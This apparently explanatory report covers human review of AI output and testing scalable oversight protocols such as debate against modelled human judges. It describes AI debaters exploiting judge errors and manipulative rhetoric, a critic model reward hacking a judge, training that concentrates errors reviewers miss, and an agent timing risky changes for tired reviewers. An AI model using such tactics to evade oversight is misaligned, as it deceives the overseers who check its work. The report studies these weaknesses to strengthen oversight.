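| Random | 56% | 39% |
| Riskiest last | 53% | 17% |

If reviewers see the riskiest changes first, extra work at the end of the day can't harm the reviews already done, so it is best to review everything. The same is true in Turan's model. If the 83 dangerous actions had all come first, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who saw everything would have let through 37% of them, compared with 42% at the best threshold. No real guard could rank the actions that well, but a better order might provide some of the benefit of a limit.

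A team can find out which kind of fatigue its reviewers have by giving them queues of different lengths and comparing their catch rates on errors planted in the first hour. If a longer queue lowers the catch rate even in that hour, reviewers are hurrying from the start, and the team needs to limit queue length. Putting risky changes first also has a drawback, because reviewers will learn that the afternoon's changes are nearly always sound, and the prevalence effect will make them less willing to flag the few that aren't.

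The order of files within a change can also affect whether reviewers find a defect. GitHub lists the files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people reviewed code with two unrelated defects in separate files, and the researchers varied which file came first. The order made no difference for one defect, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last. If 60% of reviewers would find such a defect in the first file, about 35% would find it in the last.

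The effect looks much smaller in project records. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 changes with more than one file. They counted a file as having a latent bug if a later bug fix involved it. The share of files with latent bugs rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth, though some of that difference may come from which files sort late in the alphabet. Each additional file in a change also lowered a given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60%. But files with more comments were no less likely to need a later fix, which is a reason not to judge a new layout by the number of comments.

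Both studies are about ordinary code review rather than the review of AI output. Still, showing the riskiest file first takes almost no effort, and Rahman and colleagues suggest doing this and marking files the reviewer hasn't covered.

### How long to work without a break

Laboratory evidence that vigilance declines over time has led to rules about breaks. Baggage screeners have to take one every 20 to 30 minutes, and people who check cervical samples every 10 to 15 minutes. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same decline in real work, using mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England, read by 360 experts who chose their own pace and breaks. Screening found cancer in 0.82% of the women, so targets were even rarer than in the running example.

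The share of cancers that the experts detected did not fall across 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours. Their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. The recall rate rose again after a break. The researchers think the experts became more reluctant to recall women but had been so cautious at first that this caused no detectable increase in missed cancers.

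The result might not hold for reviewers who start out less cautious. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, cancers detected fell by 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%. A code reviewer who already flags very little could lose more than 5% of their catches from a similar drop in flagging.

Longer periods of work seem to lead to more errors. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes a study of 2.9 million examinations in which longer shifts and higher volumes were associated with more major discrepancies in interpretation. In a smaller study of trainees working more than ten hours, the rate of major discrepancies rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours.

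On this evidence, a team should let reviewers choose when to rest within a session but limit the length of the working day. There is little evidence for requiring a break every 20 minutes when reviewers control their own pace. The same evidence is a reason to distrust any reviewer model that assumes performance declines as steeply in self-paced work as it does in laboratory tests with two-second trials.

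### Whether to show the AI's assessment

Many teams have a second AI system that estimates whether an output is right. They can show its estimate to the reviewer, hide it, or use it to decide some cases without a reviewer. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky derived a design from data and then tested it on new participants. With help from GPT-4o, participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true.

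The method starts with V(x), the measured share of statements people judged correctly when told that the AI gave a probability x that the statement was true. Following the AI would give the right answer with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The most accurate policy therefore automates a case when that probability exceeds V(x) and otherwise sends it to a person. This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and not on which other cases the team has automated.

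In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They did worse than the AI alone whenever the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. When the AI was completely unsure, they were right 62% of the time. In the second stage, new participants worked under five policies in random order.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
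|---|---|---|
| People judge everything without the AI's estimate | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People judge everything with the estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People judge everything and see one of three levels of estimate | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| The AI decides confident cases, and people judge the rest with the estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| The AI decides confident cases, and people judge the rest without the estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% |

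The predictions were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 if the average of the five observed results had been used as the guess for every policy. Once the AI had decided the cases it was sure about, showing its estimates on the others added almost nothing.

This was a forecast of how people would perform under new working conditions, and it needed no account of memory or attention. A cognitive model would have to predict performance better than such a curve to justify the extra work. But the curve can't predict the effect of a longer queue, because nobody varied the queue's length.

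The policy maximises accuracy, which counts misses and false alarms equally. If misses do much more harm, a team should let the AI approve outputs only when its confidence is far above 69%. Otherwise nobody will check its confident mistakes. Human judgement also adds less as the AI improves. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o's estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the best policy still sent some cases to people, but its predicted accuracy barely exceeded that of full automation.

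### Adding a second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 80% of defects and their misses are unrelated, both miss 4% of defects, so together they catch 96%. But reviewers who have the same training and read the same agent summary may overlook the same things. If, for example, 15% of defects are invisible to both, a reviewer who catches 80% of all defects is catching 94% of the visible ones. Two such reviewers together catch nearly all the visible defects, or about 85% of the total, so a third reviewer of the same kind would add almost nothing.

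More generally, if each reviewer has a miss rate m and the correlation between their misses is ρ,

chance that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

In the illustration, ρ is about 0.7. A team can estimate ρ by showing both reviewers the same planted errors. Out of 50 errors, two reviewers who miss errors independently would both miss about two, and the reviewers with shared blind spots would both miss about eight.

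A less skilled second reviewer may therefore be the better choice if their misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's. Someone like this who catches only 60% of defects would raise the total to 92%. A tester who never reads the agent's summary might fit this role. The second reviewer should also give their verdict before seeing the first one's. Adding a reviewer increases false alarms too. If each reviewer independently flags 5% of sound changes and one flag is enough to block a change, the pair will block nearly 10%.

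### Using the AI as an adviser or as a voter

An AI checker can also give its verdict independently of the reviewer. *Beyond AI advice* tests a method in which a person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen either verdict decides. The usual alternative is to show the AI's verdict to one person, who makes the final decision.

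The researchers compared the two methods using 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people in ten existing datasets. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The researchers simulated the voting method by pairing people who had judged the same cases without AI advice. Voting was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. It needed the second person in 22–49% of cases.

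Their explanation applies signal detection theory to the cases where the person and the AI disagree. Let H be a person's accuracy without help and M the AI's. A person who disagrees with the AI switches to its answer with probability A if the AI is right and W if it is wrong. If errors are independent,

accuracy with advice = HM + H(1 − M)(1 − W) + (1 − H)M × A

accuracy with voting = HM + H(1 − M)H + (1 − H)M × H.

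A and W correspond to the catch rate and the false alarm rate, so we can use them to calculate a d′ for telling good advice from bad and a criterion for taking advice at all. Across the datasets, A was 34% and W was 20%, which implies a d′ of only about 0.4 and a marked reluctance to switch. With an illustrative H of 70% and M of 80%, accuracy is 75% with advice and 83% with voting. To match voting without any rise in W, people would have to accept 64% of the good advice, which would require a d′ of about 1.2.

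Voting does best when people are good at the task but poor at judging advice. Advice can work better when the AI is much more accurate than people and they are willing to follow it. In one dataset, people could barely tell fake hotel reviews from real ones (51% accuracy), while the AI was right 87% of the time. This hurt voting because the second person was close to guessing. Advice can also work better when people and the AI are both only moderately accurate, because even a modest ability to judge advice then helps more than another mediocre vote. When the AI also explained its advice, voting was more accurate than advice in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. The model correctly predicted which method would be more accurate in 37 of 41 comparisons.

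Voting was more accurate than advice overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. In those cases voting was 10.4 percentage points more accurate, but when the AI was wrong it was 11.9 points less accurate. On these figures, advice is the better choice if accepting a wrong AI answer does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

Part of the weakness comes from shared errors, since cases that mislead an AI system apparently tend to mislead people too. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. In code review, a team could let any disagreement block the change until someone resolves it with a test, instead of taking a majority vote.

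### Paying for careful review

A better AI system can make careful human review more expensive, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's summary of their result, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, explains that when errors are rare, reviewers work hard to check outputs that are almost always right, so the pay needed to keep them checking rises sharply. A company may then rationally delay adopting a better system, accept occasional failures without review, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

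The arithmetic is simple if a company pays a bonus for every correct verdict. Let a careful check cost the reviewer $1 worth of effort and catch 60% of faults. The check changes the verdict only if the output is faulty, so it pays for itself only if

bonus × p × 0.6 ≥ $1.

When 2% of changes are faulty, the bonus must be at least $83 per correct verdict, or more than $16,000 for a day of 200 changes (all figures are illustrative). At 0.5%, it must be at least $333 per correct verdict. Ranking the changes by risk reduces the bonus needed for the riskiest ones. About 7% of the riskiest 44 in the earlier illustration are faulty, so their bonus falls to $24 per correct verdict. This fits the Wharton summary's advice that companies benefit when people can tell where an AI system is likely to fail.

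Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result. If pay depends linearly on accuracy and workers are indifferent to risk, pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p as errors become rare. Under any rule based only on accuracy, the required pay still grows without limit, but the lower bound they prove grows more slowly. For workers indifferent to risk, this bound is proportional to ln(1/p), which only about doubles when errors become a hundred times rarer. A better rule than linear pay might therefore slow the growth in required pay.

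Their solution is to pay reviewers for catching planted errors. If the team plants errors in 4% of changes and pays $42 for each one caught, the same check is again worth $1 to the reviewer. The bonuses come to about $200 a day, however rare the AI's own errors become. Yin and colleagues suggest planting real mistakes that people have already corrected.

In their model, a worker must give the right answer to earn the bonus. A code reviewer who only had to flag faulty changes could collect every bonus by flagging all 200. To prevent this, the team would have to make reviewers name the fault, or deduct money when they flag changes it knows to be sound. The model also assumes that workers care only about pay and effort, and the researchers tested it only with simulated workers. Professional pride may keep some reviewers checking for a smaller bonus, but the Wharton summary warns against relying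 on pride alone.

### Testing a redesign on real reviewers

Before adopting a redesign, a team should compare it with the old workflow in a randomised trial. It should randomise reviewers or whole weeks rather than single changes, because a reviewer tired by one workflow will still be tired if the next change falls under the other. The team must insert the planted errors before any program decides which changes to send to people. Otherwise the trial won't count the errors in changes that a workflow skips, and a workflow that skips most changes will look better than it is. The team should also compare false alarms, hours worked and delays.

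The team needs about 350 planted errors under each workflow to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share caught. At eight errors per reviewer per day, that takes 44 working days of reviewer time per workflow, and more if reviewers differ widely. Smaller studies can compare review screens. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) assigned 80 volunteers to four ways of presenting an agent's proposed actions, and each volunteer made 12 decisions. Two of the screens showed the same facts, one in chronological order and the other organised around their combined consequences, so any difference in results between them would come from the organisation alone.

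Few designs derived from a model have been tested in a randomised trial. The five fact-checking policies were, and the largest such trial tested a design based on vigilance theory. In English breast screening, two experts read each woman's mammograms, usually in the same order, so both might be tired when they reach the last cases in a batch. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* describes a trial in which one reader worked through the batch in reverse. According to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, the trial included 1,194,147 women at 46 centres, and the new order had no effect. The later analysis by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggests that this was because the experts' detection of cancer did not decline over a batch.

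Even if readers had caught fewer cancers as a batch went on, reversing the order for one of them would have helped little. If each reader's catch rate had fallen steadily from 90% to 70%, and their misses were independent, the reversal would have raised the share of cancers caught by at least one reader from 95.7% to 96.3%. A team can do this kind of calculation before paying for a trial.

The blood-cell experiment, which gave people feedback on a mix with more cancerous cells, also compared designs on real participants. Fatigue-based limits on escalation and bonuses for catching planted errors have so far been tested only in simulations. The evidence for using the AI as a voter comes from recombining old data.

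## Testing scalable oversight protocols against a modelled judge

When a judge picks the wrong winner in a debate between two AI systems, training on the verdict rewards the winner for whatever misled the judge. The mistake therefore has effects beyond that debate, whereas a code reviewer who approves a faulty change lets through one defect. Researchers who want to use debate need to know which mistakes judges make regularly, and a model of the judge is an inexpensive way to look for them before anyone trains a system on the verdicts.

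### How debate shrinks a question

Suppose two AI systems disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps, which is too long for the judge to check. The judge can ask both systems for the value after step 512. If they give different values, they disagree somewhere in the first half, and otherwise they disagree somewhere in the second half. After ten such questions, only one step is in dispute, and the judge checks only that step.

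*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a 2018 proof that, in theory, debate lets a judge who can only do quick checks settle any question in PSPACE, provided both debaters play as well as possible. PSPACE is the large class of problems that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps an astronomical amount of time.

Ordinary arguments don't divide so neatly, and a debater may build a long one whose flaw is very hard to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) studies debates that break a problem into smaller ones and proposes a protocol to deal with such arguments. AISI lists the protocol as untested in its research agenda and calls for a trial with human participants.

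Debate saves the judge time by making the whole verdict depend on a few small judgements. In the calculation, a judge who misjudges the last step picks the wrong winner, and a dishonest debater can choose where to put the false step. If the judge would misjudge 5% of the steps, the debater has about 51 places to put the false step where the judge would miss it.

The same problem arises whenever debaters can choose the question. Suppose a judge has a 5% chance of being wrong on each question, independently of the others. If the debate ends with a randomly chosen question, the judge gets it wrong 5% of the time. If a dishonest debater can choose from 20 questions, the chance that the judge is wrong on at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With 100 questions it is over 99%. The debater still has to find a question the judge gets wrong, but it can learn to do this by training on the judge's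 verdicts.

Random mistakes are much less of a threat, because a majority vote among several judges cancels most of them. But voting reinforces the errors that people share, as it did in the blood-cell experiments.

### An assumption about how often the judge is wrong

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute set out the problem formally in 2025. They treat the judge as a random function

H: X → ΔY,

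where X is the set of possible questions, Y is the set of possible answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. If the question is whether a line of code handles refunds correctly, for example, H might answer "yes" with probability 80% and "no" with probability 20%.

No protocol can be safe against every possible pattern of mistakes, so the researchers assume that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. In the debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. The researchers add a rule that lets Bob choose any set of questions that makes up no more than ε of μ. Whenever the debate puts one of these questions to the judge, Bob can replace the judge's answer.

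If Alice's case relies on the judge's errors, Bob can correct exactly those errors. He can also overturn correct answers, so even a sound argument must survive the loss of any ε-fraction of them. When both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if she has an argument that can survive this.

The rule therefore rejects some true statements. A case that depends on a single question always loses, because Bob will choose that question. Separate lines of argument may not help either if they all concern a narrow subject. Questions about one company's billing code make up far less than 1% of the questions people normally answer, so with an ε of 1% Bob could overturn every answer about that code. A commenter on the proposal raised a mathematical version of this objection.

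Bob also can't write down such a large set of questions. The proposed solution is to save a copy of Bob at the start of the debate and ask the copy about each question as it comes up. Testing the copy on questions drawn from μ shows whether it rejects too many. An earlier protocol, cross-examination, also uses saved copies, to catch debaters who change what an ambiguous phrase means halfway through. AISI points out in its agenda that experimenters can't fully reproduce this with human debaters.

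### Ordinary questions and the questions debaters produce

The assumption means little until someone specifies μ. It could be the natural distribution of questions that people normally answer or the induced distribution of questions that trained debaters end up putting to the judge, and the two may be very different.

Suppose one ordinary question in a hundred depends on an ambiguous word, and a judge gets all of those wrong and about 4% of the others, for an overall error rate of about 5%. If trained debaters steer 60% of debates towards ambiguous words, the judge will be wrong in about 62% of debates, while still getting only about 5% of ordinary questions wrong.

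Researchers can infer the induced distribution from the trained debaters' behaviour, but they may not know the natural distribution. The error rate remains an assumption in both cases. One reader asked how experiments could measure ε when nobody knows the correct answers to many important questions.

The reply offered two partial solutions. For some questions, a team of experts with more time can give better answers, and comparing the judge's answers with theirs gives some idea of ε. Alternatively, developers can raise ε until the protocol stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. The first solution doesn't cover questions that even the experts can't answer. The second finds the largest error allowance that still permits useful progress, which might be smaller than the judge's actual error rate.

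When correct answers exist, measuring a judge's error rate is manageable. If the judge answers about 300 randomly drawn questions without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. But the questions have to come from the induced distribution, which changes as the debaters learn.

A team could fit a model of the judge to questions with known answers, using features such as length and ambiguity, then use it to estimate the judge's error rate on the questions that the latest debaters produce. This estimate is an extrapolation, so the team would need to test it like any other forecast for new conditions.

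### Putting a modelled judge into the protocol

To test a protocol this way, a team first collects people's verdicts on debates with known answers, fits a model of the judge to those verdicts, and checks how well it predicts the verdicts of new people on new debates. The team then runs the protocol with three simulated judges: one that never makes mistakes, one that makes mistakes at random, and the fitted model. If the protocol works with random mistakes but fails with the fitted model, the pattern of human error causes the failure.

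A small invented example shows how much the pattern can matter. In each debate, the honest side points out one real flaw in its opponent's case, and the dishonest side makes n false objections. The judge considers each objection separately, accepting the real one with probability h and each false one with probability f. The chance of accepting at least one false objection is therefore

s = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

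If the judge accepts objections against only one side, the other side wins. Otherwise the judge sticks with a first impression, which is right with probability q. Then

accuracy = h(1 − s) + q[hs + (1 − h)(1 − s)].

Without the debate, the judge would go by first impressions and be right with probability q. In the table, q is 60% unless stated otherwise, and the criterion c is 0.

| Simulated judge (illustrative) | 1 false objection | 3 | 5 | 10 | Debate stops helping at |
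|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong at random in 13% of debates | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% | Never |
| d′ = 2 | 87% | 76% | 69% | 58% | 9 objections |
| d′ = 1 | 73% | 57% | 49% | 43% | 3 objections |
| d′ = 2, lapses on 25% of objections | 80% | 70% | 63% | 51% | 6 objections |
| d′ = 2, first impression right 40% of the time | 81% | 68% | 58% | 44% | 13 objections |

With one false objection, the first two judges are equally accurate. A researcher who used only the random judge would not discover that a dishonest debater can win by objecting to everything. Tired judges become vulnerable after fewer false objections. When prior trust is more often misplaced, as in the last row, accuracy is lower, but debate still helps at higher numbers of false objections because the first impressions it replaces are worse.

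The simulation also suggests remedies to test, such as limiting the number of objections or telling judges to demand more evidence. Raising the criterion from 0 to 1 would increase the accuracy of the judge with a d′ of 2 from 58% to 70% against ten false objections.

Researchers can use the same setup to check whether a protocol is stable, meaning that small changes in its inputs don't produce drastically different results. According to AISI's agenda, oversight protocols depend on this stability. Suppose a conclusion stands only if the judge accepts ten claims, each judged independently. If the chance of accepting each claim falls from 95% to 90%, the chance of accepting all ten falls from about 60% to 35%.

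The next step is to let the debaters search for arguments that defeat the fitted judge, and then try those arguments on people. Simulation can make this trial much smaller. An 80% chance of detecting the predicted fall from 87% to 58% requires about 36 judges in each group, whereas the same chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% requires about 390. The trial should include debates in which the model predicts that judges will do well, because otherwise poor results might only show that judges do badly in every debate.

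The team should also expect smaller effects in people than in the model, because a search for the model's worst verdicts will find some real human weaknesses and some cases where the model mispredicts people. If an argument leads the model to a wrong verdict but doesn't mislead people, their verdicts are useful for refitting the model.

### Scoring each claim in a debate

A verdict on a whole debate doesn't show where the judge went wrong. The 2025 LessWrong essay that applies signal detection theory to debate judges proposes that the judge rate how true each claim is and how confident they are, then pick a winner. Researchers could then calculate the judge's d′ and meta-d′ for individual claims.

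The proposal also uses three AI models. One debater is an ordinary model, and the other has extra training on Psych-101, the dataset behind Centaur, in the hope that it will learn to exploit human biases. A third model, with the same extra training, gives each claim a risk score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the experimenters either withhold the claim or show it with a warning.

Scoring claims would give researchers more data, since 20 debates with ten claims each provide 200 ratings instead of 20 verdicts. It could also show whether judges believed false claims or drew the wrong conclusion from claims they had rated correctly. But claims in the same debate are related, so the ratings aren't independent. Someone also has to know which claims are true, which brings back the problem of measuring ε.

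A more basic problem is that a debater can mislead with true claims. An agent defending a faulty code change might truthfully say that the change passed every test and follows the style guide, without mentioning that no test covers refunds. A judge who could perfectly distinguish true claims from false ones (a perfect d′) could still pick the wrong winner. The ratings would need a second question about how much each claim supports the conclusion.

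The essay also mistakenly mixes two tasks in its benchmarks, which equate a d′ of 1 with about 75% correct and a d′ of 2 with about 84%. The 75% figure applies to choosing between two claims, and the 84% figure to judging one claim at a time. For single claims, an unbiased judge with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time.

The warning system depends on the third model raising few false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 claims are manipulative, and the model flags seven of them along with 20% of the rest. It would flag 25 claims, 18 of them legitimate, and withholding those 18 would often hurt the honest side. Training on Psych-101 may not help much, because predicting people's choices in psychology experiments is a different skill from recognising manipulative arguments.

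The essay reports no experiment, and its author acknowledges most of the uncertainty about the third model. The scoring of claims is the best part to test first because it needs neither of the specially trained models.

### AI judges and scaling laws

Most simulations of oversight use an ordinary language model as the judge. The largest attempt to extrapolate from them is by Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat it, and gave each model a separate rating in each role. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which

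P(overseer wins) = 1/(1 + 10^((E_S − E_O)/400)),

where E_O and E_S are the ratings of the overseer and the system. A system rated 400 points higher than its overseer therefore wins about 91% of the time.

The researchers then plotted these ratings against the models' general ability, which they took from a public chatbot ranking. In debates about commonly misunderstood facts, more capable models were better at judging but no harder to judge as debaters. In a game where one model hid a backdoor in a program and another looked for it, general ability helped the model hiding the backdoor more than the one looking for it.

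They also modelled a chain in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, so oversight succeeds only if every step does. With three steps that each succeed 80% of the time, the overall success rate is 51%. When the target system was 400 points stronger in general ability than the first overseer, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games. The debate figure is close to the 50% that a judge would get by tossing a coin.

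These results are hard to apply to human judges. The finding that debate judges improve with general ability is encouraging, but it helps only if developers can replace the judge with a better one, and people don't improve with each new generation of models. A single rating also can't represent a judge who is reliable on most questions but always wrong about a few, and trained debaters would look for those few. Engels and colleagues note that their debates assume the debaters won't cooperate to deceive the judge.

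AI judges also differ too much from each other for any one of them to represent people. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate beat a single AI adviser when the judge's ability was above a threshold, much as Irving and Askell had suspected.

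Whether people or models judge better depends on the task. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested judges on questions about stories they could not read, and people did better than AI judges under every protocol. In Carro's study, AI judges that were not told what to believe ended up more accurate than people, probably because the facts were in their training data. Telling them to start from a false belief did not make them behave like misinformed people. With that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right answer 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards.

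In a debate reproduced in Elasky's full paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge marks each debater's answer as correct or incorrect separately, and can mark both incorrect. This would be useful in human experiments because researchers could count misses and false alarms separately.

### New experiments with human judges

The best recent evidence for debate comes from Carro and colleagues, whose human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The percentages imply a group of only 92 judges, and the 95% interval around the final figure runs from about 47% to 68%. The judges also started below chance, so a debate that only left them guessing would have raised their accuracy to 50%. People who heard a single adviser started at 51%, so they had less room to improve in this way.

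The study offers two practical leads, both based on judges' confidence. In the debate and group-discussion conditions combined, judges were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, but 75.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, though only 27.6% of verdicts reached that level. The researchers also combined individual verdicts into group votes weighted by confidence, and accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

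The debaters in that study argued for assigned positions and had not been trained to exploit the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when one side uses manipulative rhetoric. They wrote 68 debates about four detective stories with known culprits. In most of them, one side repeated an early framing of the case, padded its argument, used impressive jargon or committed logical fallacies. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit.

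Manipulation moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. The experiment was too small to show which technique worked best. For a judge who would otherwise be undecided, this shift adds about 0.35 to the log odds, as if the judge treated the rhetoric as a clue 1.4 times as likely to appear when that side is right as when it is wrong. A modeller could add this effect to the evidence-weighting model and calculate how many such clues it takes to outweigh a real one.

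Liu and colleagues came close to searching with simulated judges and then testing on people. They had six language models judge each manipulated debate, and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The debates they kept also moved people towards that side. But they didn't show people any of the rejected debates, so we can't tell how well the simulated judges picked out the effective ones.

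Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, each story kept the same order throughout, so the comparison is between two different pairs of stories, and the pair in which the honest side spoke second may have been harder.

About 30% of participants correctly identified which side was manipulating them. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Among those who explained their verdict, people who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the rest 46%. Both results suggest ways to help judges, such as a checklist for noting the evidence behind each argument. But better judges may simply be more likely to notice manipulation and physical evidence, so prompting others to look for them might help less than these differences suggest.

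### How training selects the errors people miss

The rhetoric in Liu's experiment came from explicit instructions. Training on human approval can produce a similar result without them, because it reinforces whatever reviewers approve.

Suppose an AI system makes two kinds of error equally often, and reviewers miss 20% of one kind and 80% of the other, or 50% overall. If developers train the next system only on approved outputs, four-fifths of the errors in its training data are the kind that reviewers usually miss. If the new system makes errors in the same proportions, reviewers miss 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 80%, or 68%, of them. After another round of training, they miss 76%. The table assumes that 10% of the first system's outputs are faulty and that reviewers never reject a sound one. All figures are illustrative.

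| System | Faulty outputs | Share of errors missed | Approval rate | Outputs that are faulty and approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 50% | 95% | 5.0% |
| Second | 5.3% | 68% | 98.3% | 3.6% |
| Third | 3.6% | 76% | 99.1% | 2.8% |

The reviewers still catch each kind of error at the same rate as they did at the start, and selection alone reduces the number of errors that get through. But the approval rate makes the system look much closer to perfect than it is. A forecast based on the first system's errors would also badly underestimate the share of errors that reviewers now miss.

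The outcome is worse if training creates new errors of the kind that reviewers miss. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe a Google DeepMind experiment in which a language model learned to solve competition mathematics problems. A judge model supplied the rewards, and the researchers knew the correct answers. The rewards kept rising during training, but the share of correct solutions rose and then fell. In the 2026 paper of the same title, the judge was a weaker model that did not change during training.

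When the researchers added a critic that argued against each solution, accuracy rose to a higher peak and stayed there. This closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. It wrote in capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. The researchers had to limit the length of its visible arguments because accuracy collapsed in early experiments without a limit. In a similar experiment with other models, the critic learned to call a solution correct in its first turn and attack it in its last.

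These judges were AI systems, so the particular tricks may not work on people. However, Liu and colleagues note that researchers have linked training on human preferences to flattery, unwarranted confidence and persuasive but flawed reasoning.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, apply the argument to AI systems that do safety research. They argue that even an honest system could produce a convincing but wrong assessment that its successor is safe. Training for approval would concentrate the system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Some mistakes would also be unlike those a person would make. Their example is an AI researcher that gives a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A judge model fitted to planted errors that resemble human ones might not predict whether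 people notice such mistakes.

Breaking the assessment into small questions solves only part of the problem. Some of those questions still require difficult judgement, such as how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another. Several answers may also be wrong for the same reason. If ten studies each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten would be wrong if it were, that chance is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight protocols, including debate, have no good way to combine such answers, but they don't measure how often these failures would occur.

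### Optimising against the reviewer model

A model that accurately predicts what reviewers miss could also help someone get errors past them. Suppose each version of a false argument has an independent 20% chance of fooling a judge. A debater who writes ten versions and uses a perfect model of the judge to pick the best one would succeed 89% of the time. Similarly, if a code reviewer caught 80% of defects in the morning but 63% in the late afternoon (illustrative figures), an agent that knew this could hold back its riskier changes until then.

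This could happen without malicious intent. Developers who train systems on human preferences already use reward models, which predict what raters will approve of. A fitted reviewer model would be a tempting replacement because it would be cheaper than people and more realistic than an ordinary AI judge. But a system trained to score well with it would learn people's blind spots along with the model's own mistakes. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws unless something else in the training prevents it.

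A team can reduce the risk by keeping the reviewer model, and the arguments that defeat it, out of the training of any system that people will review. It can also keep a separate group of human judges whose verdicts are never used to train the AI system or fit the judge model. If the model's predicted approval keeps rising while these judges become less accurate, the system has probably learned to exploit the model. Randomly assigning changes to reviewers and review times would remove the advantage of waiting until the afternoon.

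Keeping the model secret stops outside researchers from checking it. One compromise is to publish the kinds of weakness the model reveals, the changes that fixed them and the results of the human trials, but restrict access to the fitted model and the most effective arguments.
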